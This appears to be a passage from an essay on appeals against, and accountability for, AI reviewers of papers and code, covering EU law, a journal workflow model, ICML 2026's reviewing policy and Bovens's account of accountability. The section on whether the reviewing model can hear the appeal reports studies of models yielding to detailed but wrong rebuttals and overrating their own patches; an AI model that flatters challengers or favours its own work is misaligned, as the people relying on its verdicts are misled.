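Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, drew a similar list from 65 published submissions that touched on contestability. The Australian government had asked the public for comments on a draft ethics framework for AI, which included contestability among its eight principles. In the process these submissions describe, the organisation first has to decide what people can contest, who can contest it, what kind of review they get and who is accountable. People then learn that there has been a decision and that they can contest it, receive an explanation, request a review and get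 a new decision.

Most submissions borrowed these arrangements from appeals against human decisions. They allow both internal review, by the organisation that made the decision, and external review, by an ombudsman or a court. Internal review can still have an independent decider if a different person conducts it, such as another editor at the journal or another maintainer of the program.

If only authors can appeal, appeals will correct only mistaken refusals, because an author has no reason to contest a mistaken approval. If a reviewer approves the faulty invoice function, the mistake harms customers whose invoices strangers can now open, and those customers don't know that a review took place. Some of the submissions wanted other groups to be able to contest a decision on behalf of the people it affects. The information commissioner's office in the state of Victoria went further and proposed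 including people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

Reasons are also of limited use without evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They understand the decision, but they can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Stewart analysed 168 legal cases and found that challengers have to get hold of the evidence, and then the law has to recognise what happened to them as a wrong. Authors who challenge a review can face both obstacles. A journal might not release the log of a test that its AI reviewer claims to have run, or it might hear appeals about misconduct but not about errors.

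Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should create a legal right to contest AI decisions, and they classify ways of contesting along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A journal could set detailed rules in advance, such as 14 days to appeal and 30 days for an answer, or adopt a standard that says only that authors may appeal and leaves editors to work out how. The second axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right guarantees a hearing, and a substantive right also sets grounds on which the author should win, such as the reviewer overlooking a passage in the manuscript. Rules and stated grounds seem better for an AI reviewer that can block work, because it will produce many similar disputes and editors who improvise will decide them differently.

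Some mistakes can be corrected without an appeal. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues searched the literature for ways to keep an AI system open to human intervention throughout its life. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) summarises the resulting framework as five features: built-in safeguards, interactive controls, explanations, intervention requests and tools for scrutiny. An appeal is an intervention request. An interactive control might let an editor remove a false objection before the other reviewers see it, and a tool for scrutiny might let an outsider compare how often the AI reviewer rejects papers from different fields.

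### Explanations, feedback and second runs

Venues could offer authors several things that resemble an appeal but lack some part of it. An explanation gives the author the reviewer's reasons for refusal but doesn't change the decision. Advice on how to get a different result, which computer scientists call recourse, goes a little further. But as Lyons and colleagues point out, recourse in this narrow sense assumes that the decision was correct. If a reviewer has mistaken a correct number for an error, the author needs someone to withdraw the objection, not advice on how to replace the number.

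Feedback on the reviewer, such as a survey in which authors rate their reviews, can improve next year's system without changing this year's verdicts. Even an official appeals channel can end up merely collecting feedback if nobody has to answer the appeals. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Many of the 230 who had appealed had trouble with the process. The platforms often gave no instructions on how to appeal, and some users complained that they never got a response.

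Running the model again until it approves is not an appeal either. Suppose a reviewer approves a faulty change in 20% of sessions. A programmer who can run the reviewer up to five times and keep the first approval will get the change through 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$), although nobody has shown that the original objection was wrong. A second run helps if the model refused sound work by chance, but does little if the work falls into one of the model's blind spots, since the model will keep making the same mistake. A venue that allows reruns should therefore count all the verdicts, not just the most favourable one.

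### What European law grants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 permits such decisions in certain cases, including when the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. In these two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person "at least the right to obtain human intervention", to express their point of view and to contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, official guidance suggests that the organisation must review the decision internally but does not specify how. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this is closer to a standard than a rule.

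Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system, including those in which a human makes the final decision with the system's help. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. The article entitles the affected person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, although *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) presents the article as an extension of the right to contest. To get the decision reversed, the person needs some other right or procedure.

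An author whose paper a conference rejects will probably find little help in either article. If a model advises and an editor decides, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 doesn't apply. That argument is weaker if the editor adopts the model's verdicts without reading the papers. It is also debatable whether one rejection affects the author significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. She can submit the paper elsewhere, but Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues note in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that publication decisions shape careers through hiring, promotion and grants. Article 86 may not apply either, because reviewing papers for a journal is not clearly one of the high-risk uses just mentioned.

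A refused code change is an even weaker case, because the verdict is about a piece of software and usually has no legal effect on the person who wrote the change. This could change if an employer used such verdicts to rate its programmers or decide whom to dismiss, because the decision would then be about a person and have serious effects. For ordinary reviews, though, authors depend on whatever appeal the venue or project chooses to provide.

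### A right of reply before human review

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, propose a workflow for journals in which authors can contest an AI review before it influences anyone. The article appeared in *Management Science*, which received 4,710 submissions in 2024 and 5,735 in 2025. The workflow has these steps:

1. The journal's own AI tool reviews each new submission against criteria that the journal has tested.
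2. The authors answer or rebut the criticisms in a separate document, or withdraw the paper. They cannot revise the manuscript at this stage.
3. Human reviewers receive the manuscript, the AI review and the authors' response.
4. An editor decides on the basis of the human reviewers' reports.

The AI review does not recommend accepting or rejecting the paper. Authors can reply to it, as they could at AAAI-26, but in this process the exchange ends before the human reviewers start.

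This process gives authors standing to challenge a review, access to the criticisms, and human deciders who can disregard a false objection. However, no one is required to give authors a recorded answer on whether a rebuttal succeeded. There is also no appeal after the verdict, so if a human reviewer adopts the AI reviewer's mistake despite the rebuttal, authors have to rely on the journal's ordinary procedures.

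Bhargava and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine whether the workflow would improve decisions. Each paper has a true quality, which is a single number, and every reviewer estimates it with some random error. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, so lower is better. A human reviewer's variance depends on skill, $\theta_H$, and on the time $t$ spent on the paper, through a function $\tau(t)$ that rises from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns. If $m$ reviewers make independent errors, the variance of their average is

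$$V_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{m\,\theta_H\,\tau(t)}$$

In the new workflow, each reviewer's report is a blend of their own estimate and the AI review. If the AI review has weight $\omega$ in the blend and quality $\theta_Z$, the variance becomes

$$V_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\omega^2}{\theta_Z} + \frac{(1-\omega)^2}{m\,\theta_H\,\tau(t)}$$

If the journal adds reviewers or gives them more time, the second term shrinks but the first does not, because all the reviewers have absorbed the same AI error.

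The main result is that a journal can go from three reviewers to two, keep the total reviewing time the same, and still estimate quality more accurately. This can hold even if the AI review is less accurate on its own than any of the humans. In a numerical example, a single human reviewer has a variance of 1.43 and the AI review a variance of 2.00. The first and third rows below are Bhargava and colleagues' figures, and the others follow from the same formulas:

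| Panel (same total human time) | Weight on AI review | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | none | 0.476 |
| Two humans | none | 0.598 |
| Two humans with AI review | 20% | 0.463 |
| Two humans with AI review | 40% | 0.535 |
| Three humans with AI review | 20% | 0.385 |

The improvement comes from the AI review, which adds another opinion and more than makes up for the lost reviewer. Bhargava and colleagues attribute it to the remaining reviewers having more time for each paper, but the second row shows that two reviewers with more time do worse than three with less. A journal that can still find three reviewers would do better to keep all three and add the AI review.

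The benefit with two reviewers is small and depends on how much they trust the AI. In this example, the new arrangement beats three unaided humans only if the reviewers give the AI review a weight between about 15% and 31%. Nobody can set that weight directly, but Bhargava and colleagues suggest estimating it by withholding the AI review from a random group of reviewers, which would also show whether the others rely on it too much.

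The model assumes that the AI review is right on average and that its errors are unrelated to the human reviewers' errors. These assumptions leave out mistakes that an appeal is meant to correct. If the AI review instead undervalued one kind of paper by 0.6, on a scale where a human reviewer with unlimited time is typically off by 1, the advantage of the third row over the first would disappear for those papers. The model also doesn't include the authors' response as a separate step, so it can't measure how much the right of reply improves decisions. Bhargava and colleagues present the workflow as a starting point for experiments, which seems the right way to read the result.

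### What publishers offer now

In the preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, Li (2026) considered disputes in which authors disclose that they used AI and believe that a reviewer marked them down for it. Li examined 15 policy documents from 10 publishers, conferences and other bodies, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, NeurIPS and ICLR, and found that none of the 10 has an appeal or complaint channel specific to AI. This finding doesn't show that authors can't appeal against AI-written reviews.

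Nine of the 10 organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth bans text written by language models. Eight of the nine want the disclosure in the paper itself, where reviewers see it. Only Wiley states that using AI to develop a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and it does so in its guidance for authors, not in its instructions to reviewers. Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI assistance lowered the average rating of manuscripts, so authors have reason to worry about disclosure. If honest authors receive lower ratings and have no remedy, others will learn not to disclose their use of AI.

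Several of the organisations have general appeals procedures, and an author could presumably use one to dispute an AI-written review. Li proposes extending these procedures explicitly to disputes about disclosed AI use rather than building a separate system. The same approach would suit AI reviews, but the procedures would have to give authors more information. An author who suspects that her disclosure counted against her would need the reviews and scores. An author disputing an AI review would also need to know that a model wrote it, and which version and instructions the journal used.

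Li studied only public documents, so editors may have internal guidance that the study doesn't cover. Li also chose organisations for their influence, so smaller publishers may have different policies. Policies change quickly, and Li last checked the documents in April 2026.

### Whether the reviewing model can hear the appeal

The easiest way to appeal against an AI review is to ask the model to reconsider in the same conversation. The reviewer then judges a complaint about itself, which fails one of the five conditions. There is also experimental evidence that models handle such complaints badly.

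*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared two ways of presenting a model with a disagreement. Either a user disputed the model's answer in a follow-up message, or the model saw both answers at once and judged between them. Models were more likely to side with the user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual remarks also swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the remarks contained no justification.

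The experiment did not involve reviews of papers or code, and newer models may behave differently. But the models' tendency to be swayed by detailed reasoning is worrying, because authors usually argue in detail. An author who does not realise she has made a mistake will defend the work in good faith, and her rebuttal may look as careful as one from an author who is right.

A model might also defend its review too stubbornly. Khullar and colleagues found that models overrated their own patches in the conversation where they had written them, and models could overrate their own reviews in a similar way. A model that never gives way is as useless for appeals as one that always does, because neither responds to the merits of the reply.

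To find out whether a model's verdicts move with the evidence, a venue can collect refusals that it knows to be correct or mistaken and send the model different replies:

- a sound rebuttal of a mistaken refusal
- a detailed but unsound rebuttal of a correct refusal
- a confident claim, with no argument, that the reviewer is wrong
- a neutral request to look again

Sound rebuttals should reverse most mistaken refusals. Unsound rebuttals and confident claims should reverse few correct refusals, ideally no more than the neutral request does. The venue should also test the confident claim on mistaken refusals. A model that drops a false objection merely because someone insists reaches the right verdict, but it would probably drop a true objection just as readily.

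Appeals can easily do more harm than good if the model reverses too many of its correct objections. In the earlier example of 1,000 program changes, the reviewer objected to 125, of which 45 were sound and 80 faulty. Suppose every programmer appeals and the model reverses 90% of its mistaken objections and 60% of its correct ones. It then releases about 40 sound changes, but also 48 faulty ones, and the number of faults that reach users rises from 20 to 68. If it reversed only 10% of its correct objections, the number would rise to 28. Programmers with sound changes would be equally satisfied in both cases, so a manager can't tell from their satisfaction which kind of model the company has.

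Kim and Khashabi's comparison suggests that it would be better to show a new session the objection and the reply side by side, without saying which came from the reviewer. The session could judge them in both orders, in case the order matters. A narrow question also helps. In the dispute over the air pollution paper, a new session could check whether the lines cited by the expert correct the bias, without having to judge who argued better.

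This works for disputes about what a manuscript contains. It would not have settled the particle physics dispute, which was about whether the authors had to supply the missing details. Someone with authority over the journal's standards has to decide that. The model could still find the relevant passages and policies for that person, which would shorten the appeal somewhat.

Many submitters in the consultation that Lyons and colleagues studied also wanted a human to conduct the review, but some warned that human reviewers get tired, become complacent and have biases of their own. Bhargava and colleagues cite experiments by Liel and Zalmanson in which people often adopted an AI system's wrong recommendations, even on tasks they could do perfectly without help. One reason was that they were uncomfortable disagreeing with a system that an institution had endorsed. An editor who hears an appeal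 against the journal's own AI reviewer is in much the same position. People conformed less when they thought their decisions had serious consequences, which may protect authors to some extent. The editor could also read the disputed passage, the objection and the reply before seeing the AI reviewer's overall assessment of the paper.

### What appeals cost and whom they favour

Appeals take up the time of editors and reviewers, who are already in short supply. Bhargava and colleagues model the average wait for a decision as $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, where $\mu$ is the number of papers a journal can handle in a month and $\lambda$ is the number it receives. If a journal can handle 100 papers and receives 90, the average wait is a tenth of a month. If appeals take as much time each month as reviewing five papers, the wait doubles to a fifth of a month for everyone, including authors who never appeal.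 Real journals don't follow this formula exactly, but a small amount of extra work causes long delays when there is little spare capacity.

Replying to every AI review also takes authors' time and adds a step to every submission. If the criticisms are generic or minor, most of that effort is wasted. Bhargava and colleagues answer that the reply should be short and that catching a misunderstanding early can save months. They suggest tracking whether the problems the AI raises predict editorial decisions, and changing the instructions if they don't.

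Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which discusses AI in government, gives another reply to the worry about cost. One person's challenge can uncover a systemic error, and correcting it can save money in the long run. This argument is stronger for AI reviewers than for human ones, because one model may review every paper. If the model has been requiring particle physicists to publish details that aren't normally expected in their field, the journal can respond to one successful appeal by correcting the model's instructions for all later papers and rechecking those already reviewed.

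If an editor overrules the model for one author without recording why, the next author affected by the same mistake will have to make the same case again. A journal that records the objection, the reply and the reason for the decision can search for other rejections based on that mistake.

Such records also help address the complaint that appeals favour persistent authors. People with more time, confidence or experience are more likely to appeal, and a fluent writer may present the same facts more persuasively. Persistence is less of an advantage if authors can appeal each verdict only once, must keep within a length limit and must point to specific evidence. These rules don't help authors who never appeal. If only 15 of 45 wrongly refused authors appeal, 30 are left with the wrong verdict even if every appeal is decided correctly.

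Some of the Australian submissions argued that organisations should look for mistakes themselves, rather than leave the whole burden of contesting a decision to the people it harmed. A journal could have a second editor examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the sample contained as many mistakes as the appeals did, the journal would know that only some wrongly refused authors were appealing. The sample should also include approvals, because authors are unlikely to complain when the reviewer wrongly approves their papers.

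## Who answers for a model's review

An appeal can overturn a mistaken verdict without anyone explaining how the mistake happened. Suppose an AI reviewer approves the faulty invoice function, and for a month strangers can open customers' invoices. A programmer can fix the line in a minute, but the customers will also want someone to explain why it was approved, and they have little reason to trust the explanation if that person has nothing to lose.

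### What accountability requires

The word "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wanted a definition strict enough to show whether European Union officials were accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

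At a journal, the actor might be an editor, and the forum might be the scientific society that owns it. If the society can ask why the editor accepted a paper with a broken proof, and can decline to renew her contract, she is accountable to it. She remains accountable even if the society always likes her answers, because Bovens requires only that consequences be possible.

He speaks of consequences rather than sanctions because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman often cannot fine an agency but still gets people compensated. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

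Transparency is not enough for accountability. A conference could publish every AI review, along with the model's instructions, and still refuse to answer questions about them. Publication makes it easier for a forum to hold the conference to account, but a specific forum still has to examine the material.

Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, since the person who caused a mistake need not be the one who answers for it. In Britain and the Netherlands, a minister answers to parliament for what civil servants do. In the same way, an editor can answer for a false objection that a model produced.

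Legal liability is only one form of accountability. Bovens lists five kinds of forum that can hold someone to account: courts, political bodies, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and clients or interest groups. A referee who approves a broken proof has probably broken no law, but the editor can question him about it and stop inviting him to review.

Finally, Bovens separates accountability from control. A manager who writes careful instructions for an AI reviewer controls what it does, but accountability mostly comes afterwards, when someone has to justify what happened.

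### Whether the model itself could answer

The argument that a model can't be the accountable party has three premises:

1. An accountable party must be able to face consequences.
2. A model can't face consequences in the sense that matters.
3. Someone must be accountable for a review that other people rely on.

It follows that a person or an organisation must answer for the review.

Bovens mentions an objection to premise 1, that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. On that view a model comes close to being accountable, because it will explain its review at any time and answer as many questions as the author has. Bovens replies that without possible consequences the actor is only supplying information. A model's explanations are also an unreliable guide to what produced its verdict, so it does poorly even at explaining itself, the part of accountability that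 seems to suit it best.

Premise 2 has more obvious support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that nobody can currently fire an AI system, revoke its professional licence or imprison it, and that it cannot compensate the people it harms. One reply is that similar things do happen to models. A conference can stop using a bad AI reviewer, which resembles firing it, and the vendor can retrain it.

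The reply overlooks one purpose of consequences. Bovens notes that officials who expect a forum to judge them badly often change their conduct in advance. A referee who could lose his own papers may reread a difficult page before calling it wrong. An AI reviewer runs on the same weights and instructions whether or not the conference is thinking of replacing it, so the threat can't make it more careful unless somebody puts the threat in the prompt. (The prompt in the *Nature* study did warn of expert checks, but the models had nothing to lose by ignoring the warning.)

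Retraining is a better candidate because it changes later behaviour. If a vendor penalises false objections in training, the next version will probably raise fewer of them. But this is control, much like rewriting the instructions, because the vendor chooses what to penalise and the model never has to justify a review to a forum. If the conference drops the model, the penalty falls on the vendor, which loses a customer.

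Premise 2 might not hold for every future system. An AI reviewer that built a reputation across many conferences, and took more care to protect it, would be harder to distinguish from a human referee. *AICID* (2026) proposes unique identifiers for AI authors, which would at least let such a record accumulate. But it also links each identifier to the human operator who deployed the system, so that readers can trace the work to a person.

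Premise 3 faces a problem that already exists in human science, where often no single scientist in a large collaboration can answer for the whole paper. Mirończuk (2026) reports in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that Levy uses this to argue that journals can't exclude AI from authorship merely because it can't answer for a paper. The same requirement would exclude the humans in a team of hundreds if none of them could answer for the whole paper.

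Mirończuk argues that contributors need to be able to understand, justify and defend only the claims in their own contributions. The same standard works for reviewing. A referee on a panel should be able to defend every objection in his own report, including any that came from a model, but need not defend the panel's decision.

Mirończuk also holds that a model can't meet this standard because it can't understand, justify or defend a claim. This is a weaker reason for excluding models than the fact that they face no consequences. The AI objection about the eigenvalue problem came with quotations and a test that anyone could repeat, which is more justification than many referees offer. Whether the model understood the objection is debatable, but either way, an editor who finds it careless has nobody to hold to account unless a person or an organisation takes responsibility for the model.

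Bovens observes that most Western countries hold organisations liable as single actors, so a court doesn't have to find out which employee did what. A conference can likewise answer for its AI reviewer without a person approving each review, although people commonly demand a human in every decision.

### Why journals refuse models authorship

Two bodies that advise journals have applied similar reasoning to authorship. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) argued that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. It added that they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements because they aren't legal entities.

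The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors reaches the same rule without relying on the legal point. According to its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors must be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and chatbots can't be. The humans who submit the work are therefore responsible for all of it.

COPE's point about legal status is the weaker of its two reasons. A legislature could allow software to hold copyright, but the software would still have nothing to lose by publishing a false result. COPE's main reason, which is the same as ICMJE's, doesn't depend on the law.

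ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* gives another reason for making humans responsible, which is that AI output can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. This is a good reason to check the output today. It would be a much weaker reason if models became more accurate than the people checking them, but readers misled by a remaining error would still need someone to answer for it.

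These rules were a response to models that write papers. ICMJE also covers reviewers, in a section on AI added in 2026, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires reviewers to follow the journal's policy, and asks those who use AI to disclose it and ensure that the content is valid. This works for a referee who consults a chatbot, but if the journal runs the model itself, there is no referee to hold to the rule. ICMJE's general principle that "humans are ultimately responsible" doesn't specify who is responsible in that case.

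A rule that names the responsible person achieves little if nothing happens when that person fails. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 contained hundreds of AI-invented references between them, and that their authors faced criticism but no tangible consequences. Journals have a stronger remedy in retraction, which COPE now advises when there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

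### Choosing among the candidates

When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders can't easily tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. An AI review passes through at least four pairs of hands, belonging to the vendor that trained the model, the organisation that deployed it, the person who used it and the editor who acted on the result. (In software, the editor's counterpart is the maintainer, who decides which changes enter the program.)

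*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that responsibility follow control over the action, knowledge of the risk, the capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties. On these criteria, the answer depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A referee copied a false objection from a chatbot | The referee | He could have checked the passage |
| An editor rejected a paper over an objection that its authors had refuted | The editor | She had both documents and made the decision |
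| A journal's instructions made its model demand data that the field keeps private | The journal | It wrote the instructions and can see all the reviews |
| A vendor switched to a version that ignores appendices and told nobody | The vendor | Only the vendor knew about the change |

The person who used the model is the easiest to identify of those who might answer for its review. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a referee may adopt a model's criticism if he has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it from his own understanding of the paper. Ye worries about "unowned judgment", an AI-shaped evaluation that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

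This works only if the forum can find out what the person did. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might take it for laziness. Reviewers could have similar reasons to hide it. PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, labels AI-supported reviews and keeps them off the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site can't accurately credit the person as the author. The reviewer still has to follow the site's code of conduct, so someone who discloses AI use loses credit but remains responsible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects credit and responsibility to stay together, at least initially, with whoever created the AI system. That arrangement gives people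 less reason to hide what the system did.

An editor should answer for the decision and for any objection she relied on, but she may know the paper less directly than her position suggests. In the ICML 2026 survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 75 of 160 area chairs had used a language model for their duties, though the conference had given them no specific guidance on doing so. Of the 72 who described how they used it, 46% had it combine the views of different reviewers. An area chair may therefore defend a decision using a model's summary of reviews that models helped to write.

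The organisation that deploys an AI reviewer is the best candidate to answer for its recurring mistakes, because it sees all the reviews and can correct the model's instructions. The risk is that no one in the organisation feels responsible. Bovens describes a common solution, in which the person at the top answers to outsiders and then holds subordinates to account. A conference could name one program chair to do this for its AI reviewer.

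Although the vendor knows the model best, it knows less about the paper than anyone else involved. It usually has no relationship with the author, so it has no obligation to explain anything to her. It makes more sense for the vendor to answer to the conference, under a contract that requires it to give notice of new versions and known defects.

An author who gets a faulty review can't tell whether the venue, its editor or the vendor failed, and she shouldn't have to find out before anyone will talk to her. If the venue ran the model, the venue should answer her first and then take the matter up with its editor or vendor.

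### Full personal responsibility at ICML 2026

When a referee uses a model privately, most venues hold the referee responsible for the review. ICML 2026 applied this rule on a large scale. Its reviewers were fully responsible for their reviews regardless of the tools they used, and could face disciplinary action for invented content. ICLR has a similar rule.

ICML had two policies for reviewers. The conservative one banned language models. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

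Kim, Deng and colleagues used the two policies to run a randomised experiment. Five of the 11 authors were also program or integrity chairs of the conference, so they were partly studying their own rules. They took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and switched a random 10% of them to the ban:

| Average outcome | Switched to the ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
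|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policies made almost no difference to decisions, scores or confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

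A paper under the permissive policy could still have reviewers who worked under the ban, which blurs this comparison. The researchers therefore also randomised 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, and compared reviews of the same paper. Average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071) on 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, and the difference in rated quality disappeared.

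These results show the effect of the rules rather than of model-written reviews, because the rules only partly changed reviewers' behaviour. Among the randomised reviewers, a detector classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. If letting a model write some of the text raised a reviewer's score by half a point, this 13-percentage-point gap would raise the average score by only about 0.07, close to the limit of what the experiment could detect.

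The experiment is better evidence about light use. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy said they had used a model in some way. With that gap, an effect of only 0.1 points per user would also move the average by about 0.07 points. Both calculations are rough because detectors make mistakes and the survey did not compare randomised groups. The two groups gave similar scores but may have caught different faults.

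### What reviewers said about their own reviews

Of the 732 reviewers under the ban, 165 (22.5%) used a model anyway. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one prohibited use. About 24% of the permissive group had brainstormed feedback, questions or edge cases with a model, 16% had used one to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% had asked it for strengths or weaknesses. In the same group, 41% had used one to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention.

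The true rates could be higher or lower. The survey was anonymous, but only 1,486 of almost 18,000 reviewers and about 2,000 chairs responded. ICML also excluded reviewers it had already caught, and those it had rewarded for good reviewing were more likely to take part. People who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed.

Among reviewers who had used a model, about 84% said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. ICML's rule required all of them to stand behind every such claim, but about one in six did not fully do so.

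Respondents may also have overstated how carefully they checked the output. About 76% said that using a model saved them time. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% claimed both to have saved time and to have checked the output very carefully. This is possible, especially for someone who only had a few sentences polished, but checking a model's account of a proof can take as long as reading the proof.

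About 69% of these reviewers reported that using a model did not change their sense of ownership of the review, 20% reported an increase and 11% a decrease. But reviewers can feel that a review is their own and still be unable to defend it. ICML could have checked whether they could by picking a few reviews at random and asking the reviewers to explain an objection without help.

### The rejected papers

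ICML penalized reviewers for breaking the ban, not for writing bad reviews. It found that 506 reviewers under the ban had used a model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who review other papers as a condition of submitting their own, and ICML rejected 497 papers they had submitted. It deleted all 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule.

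The strongest point in ICML's favour is that the reviewers had agreed to the ban. ICML applied it to nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy, and had warned beforehand that it might reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in their duties. A person checked every flagged review, and ICML estimates the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. For 7,041 papers, authors had also asked for reviewers who used no models, and a promise to them would mean little if reviewers could break it without penalty.

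argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ben Recht, calls the whole exercise absurd. Recht argues that acceptance at ICML is close to random and that the process overloads people until they hand the work to models. On his view, punishing them protects trust in something that no longer deserves it. He also mocks the evidence behind the policy, since one of the surveys had only 74 responses. His claim about randomness goes too far, because the NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers agreed more often than chance would predict. His point about workload is better, and many of the rule-breakers in ICML's own survey made it too.

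Another objection is that the penalty also punished people who had done nothing wrong. ICML's papers came from 76,159 authors, an average of at least three per paper. A student could lose a paper because a senior co-author pasted somebody else's manuscript into a chatbot. Bovens considers collective punishment hard to reconcile with modern moral and legal practice, except perhaps in small groups that decide things together. That exception may cover a team of three but probably not one of 20. ICML could reply that all the co-authors benefit when one of them does the required reviewing, and that a penalty for the reviewer alone would have to wait until the following year.

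The penalties also missed most of the people who broke the ban. About 11,000 reviewers worked under it. If 22.5% of them used a model, as in the survey, roughly 2,500 broke the ban, and ICML caught 506. This low detection rate weakens the claim that the penalties restored trust, though it doesn't make it unfair to punish those caught.

The penalties have a more basic limitation as a way of making reviewers answer for their reviews. ICML states that it did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. It therefore punished reviewers for using a model even if the resulting review was accurate, and the penalties did not apply to careless reviews that people wrote themselves. ICML's account also doesn't mention giving reviewers a chance to explain themselves before it rejected their papers, although questioning the actor is part of accountability as Bovens defines it. The penalties are defensible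 as a way to enforce a promise. To hold reviewers accountable for their judgement, ICML would have to ask them to defend it, as many survey respondents proposed when they suggested judging reviewers by the reviews they sign.

### Blame without control

The reviewers at ICML chose to use a model, but an employee whose company sends her every model-written change for approval may not have had a choice. If there are too many changes for her to read and one of them exposes customers' invoices, the company can blame her because she approved it.

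Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame when a system they had little real control over fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Ye sees a related tension when a person keeps formal responsibility for a judgement whose substance came largely from an AI system.

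Holding a person fully responsible can easily create a moral crumple zone, because it assigns blame regardless of how much control the person had. An editor who must process 60 AI reviews in a morning has very little control, even if the software lets her reject any of them, whereas a referee with a month to read three papers has plenty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a person who approves an automated system's output in name only can make the system look accountable when nobody has really reviewed its work.

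### When a signature means that someone has read the work

The speed of AI reviewing makes this problem hard to avoid. The AAAI-26 system produced its 22,977 reviews in less than a day, but a person who spent ten minutes approving each one would have needed about 3,830 hours, or nearly 480 eight-hour days. Ten minutes is also too short to check even one difficult objection against a paper. AAAI inspected only the critical cases, which was at least honest, because nobody claimed to have approved the rest.

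The same thing happens in programming. Suppose a maintainer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour and has two hours a day for it. If coding assistants send her 3,000 lines a day, she can read 600 of them. She can approve the other 2,400 unread or let them pile up, and her employer will probably notice a backlog sooner than unread approvals.

Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The line doesn't certify that the code is correct. In a separate "Reviewed-by" line, a named person vouches for having carried out a technical review. Under the kernel's guidance on coding assistants, only humans may add a sign-off, and whoever submits AI-generated code is responsible for reviewing it.

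GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting code, took a similar approach when it launched its AI reviewer, Copilot. The reviewer could comment on a change but couldn't give an approval the project required. Rules like these make a named person accountable for each change, but don't guarantee that the person has read it.

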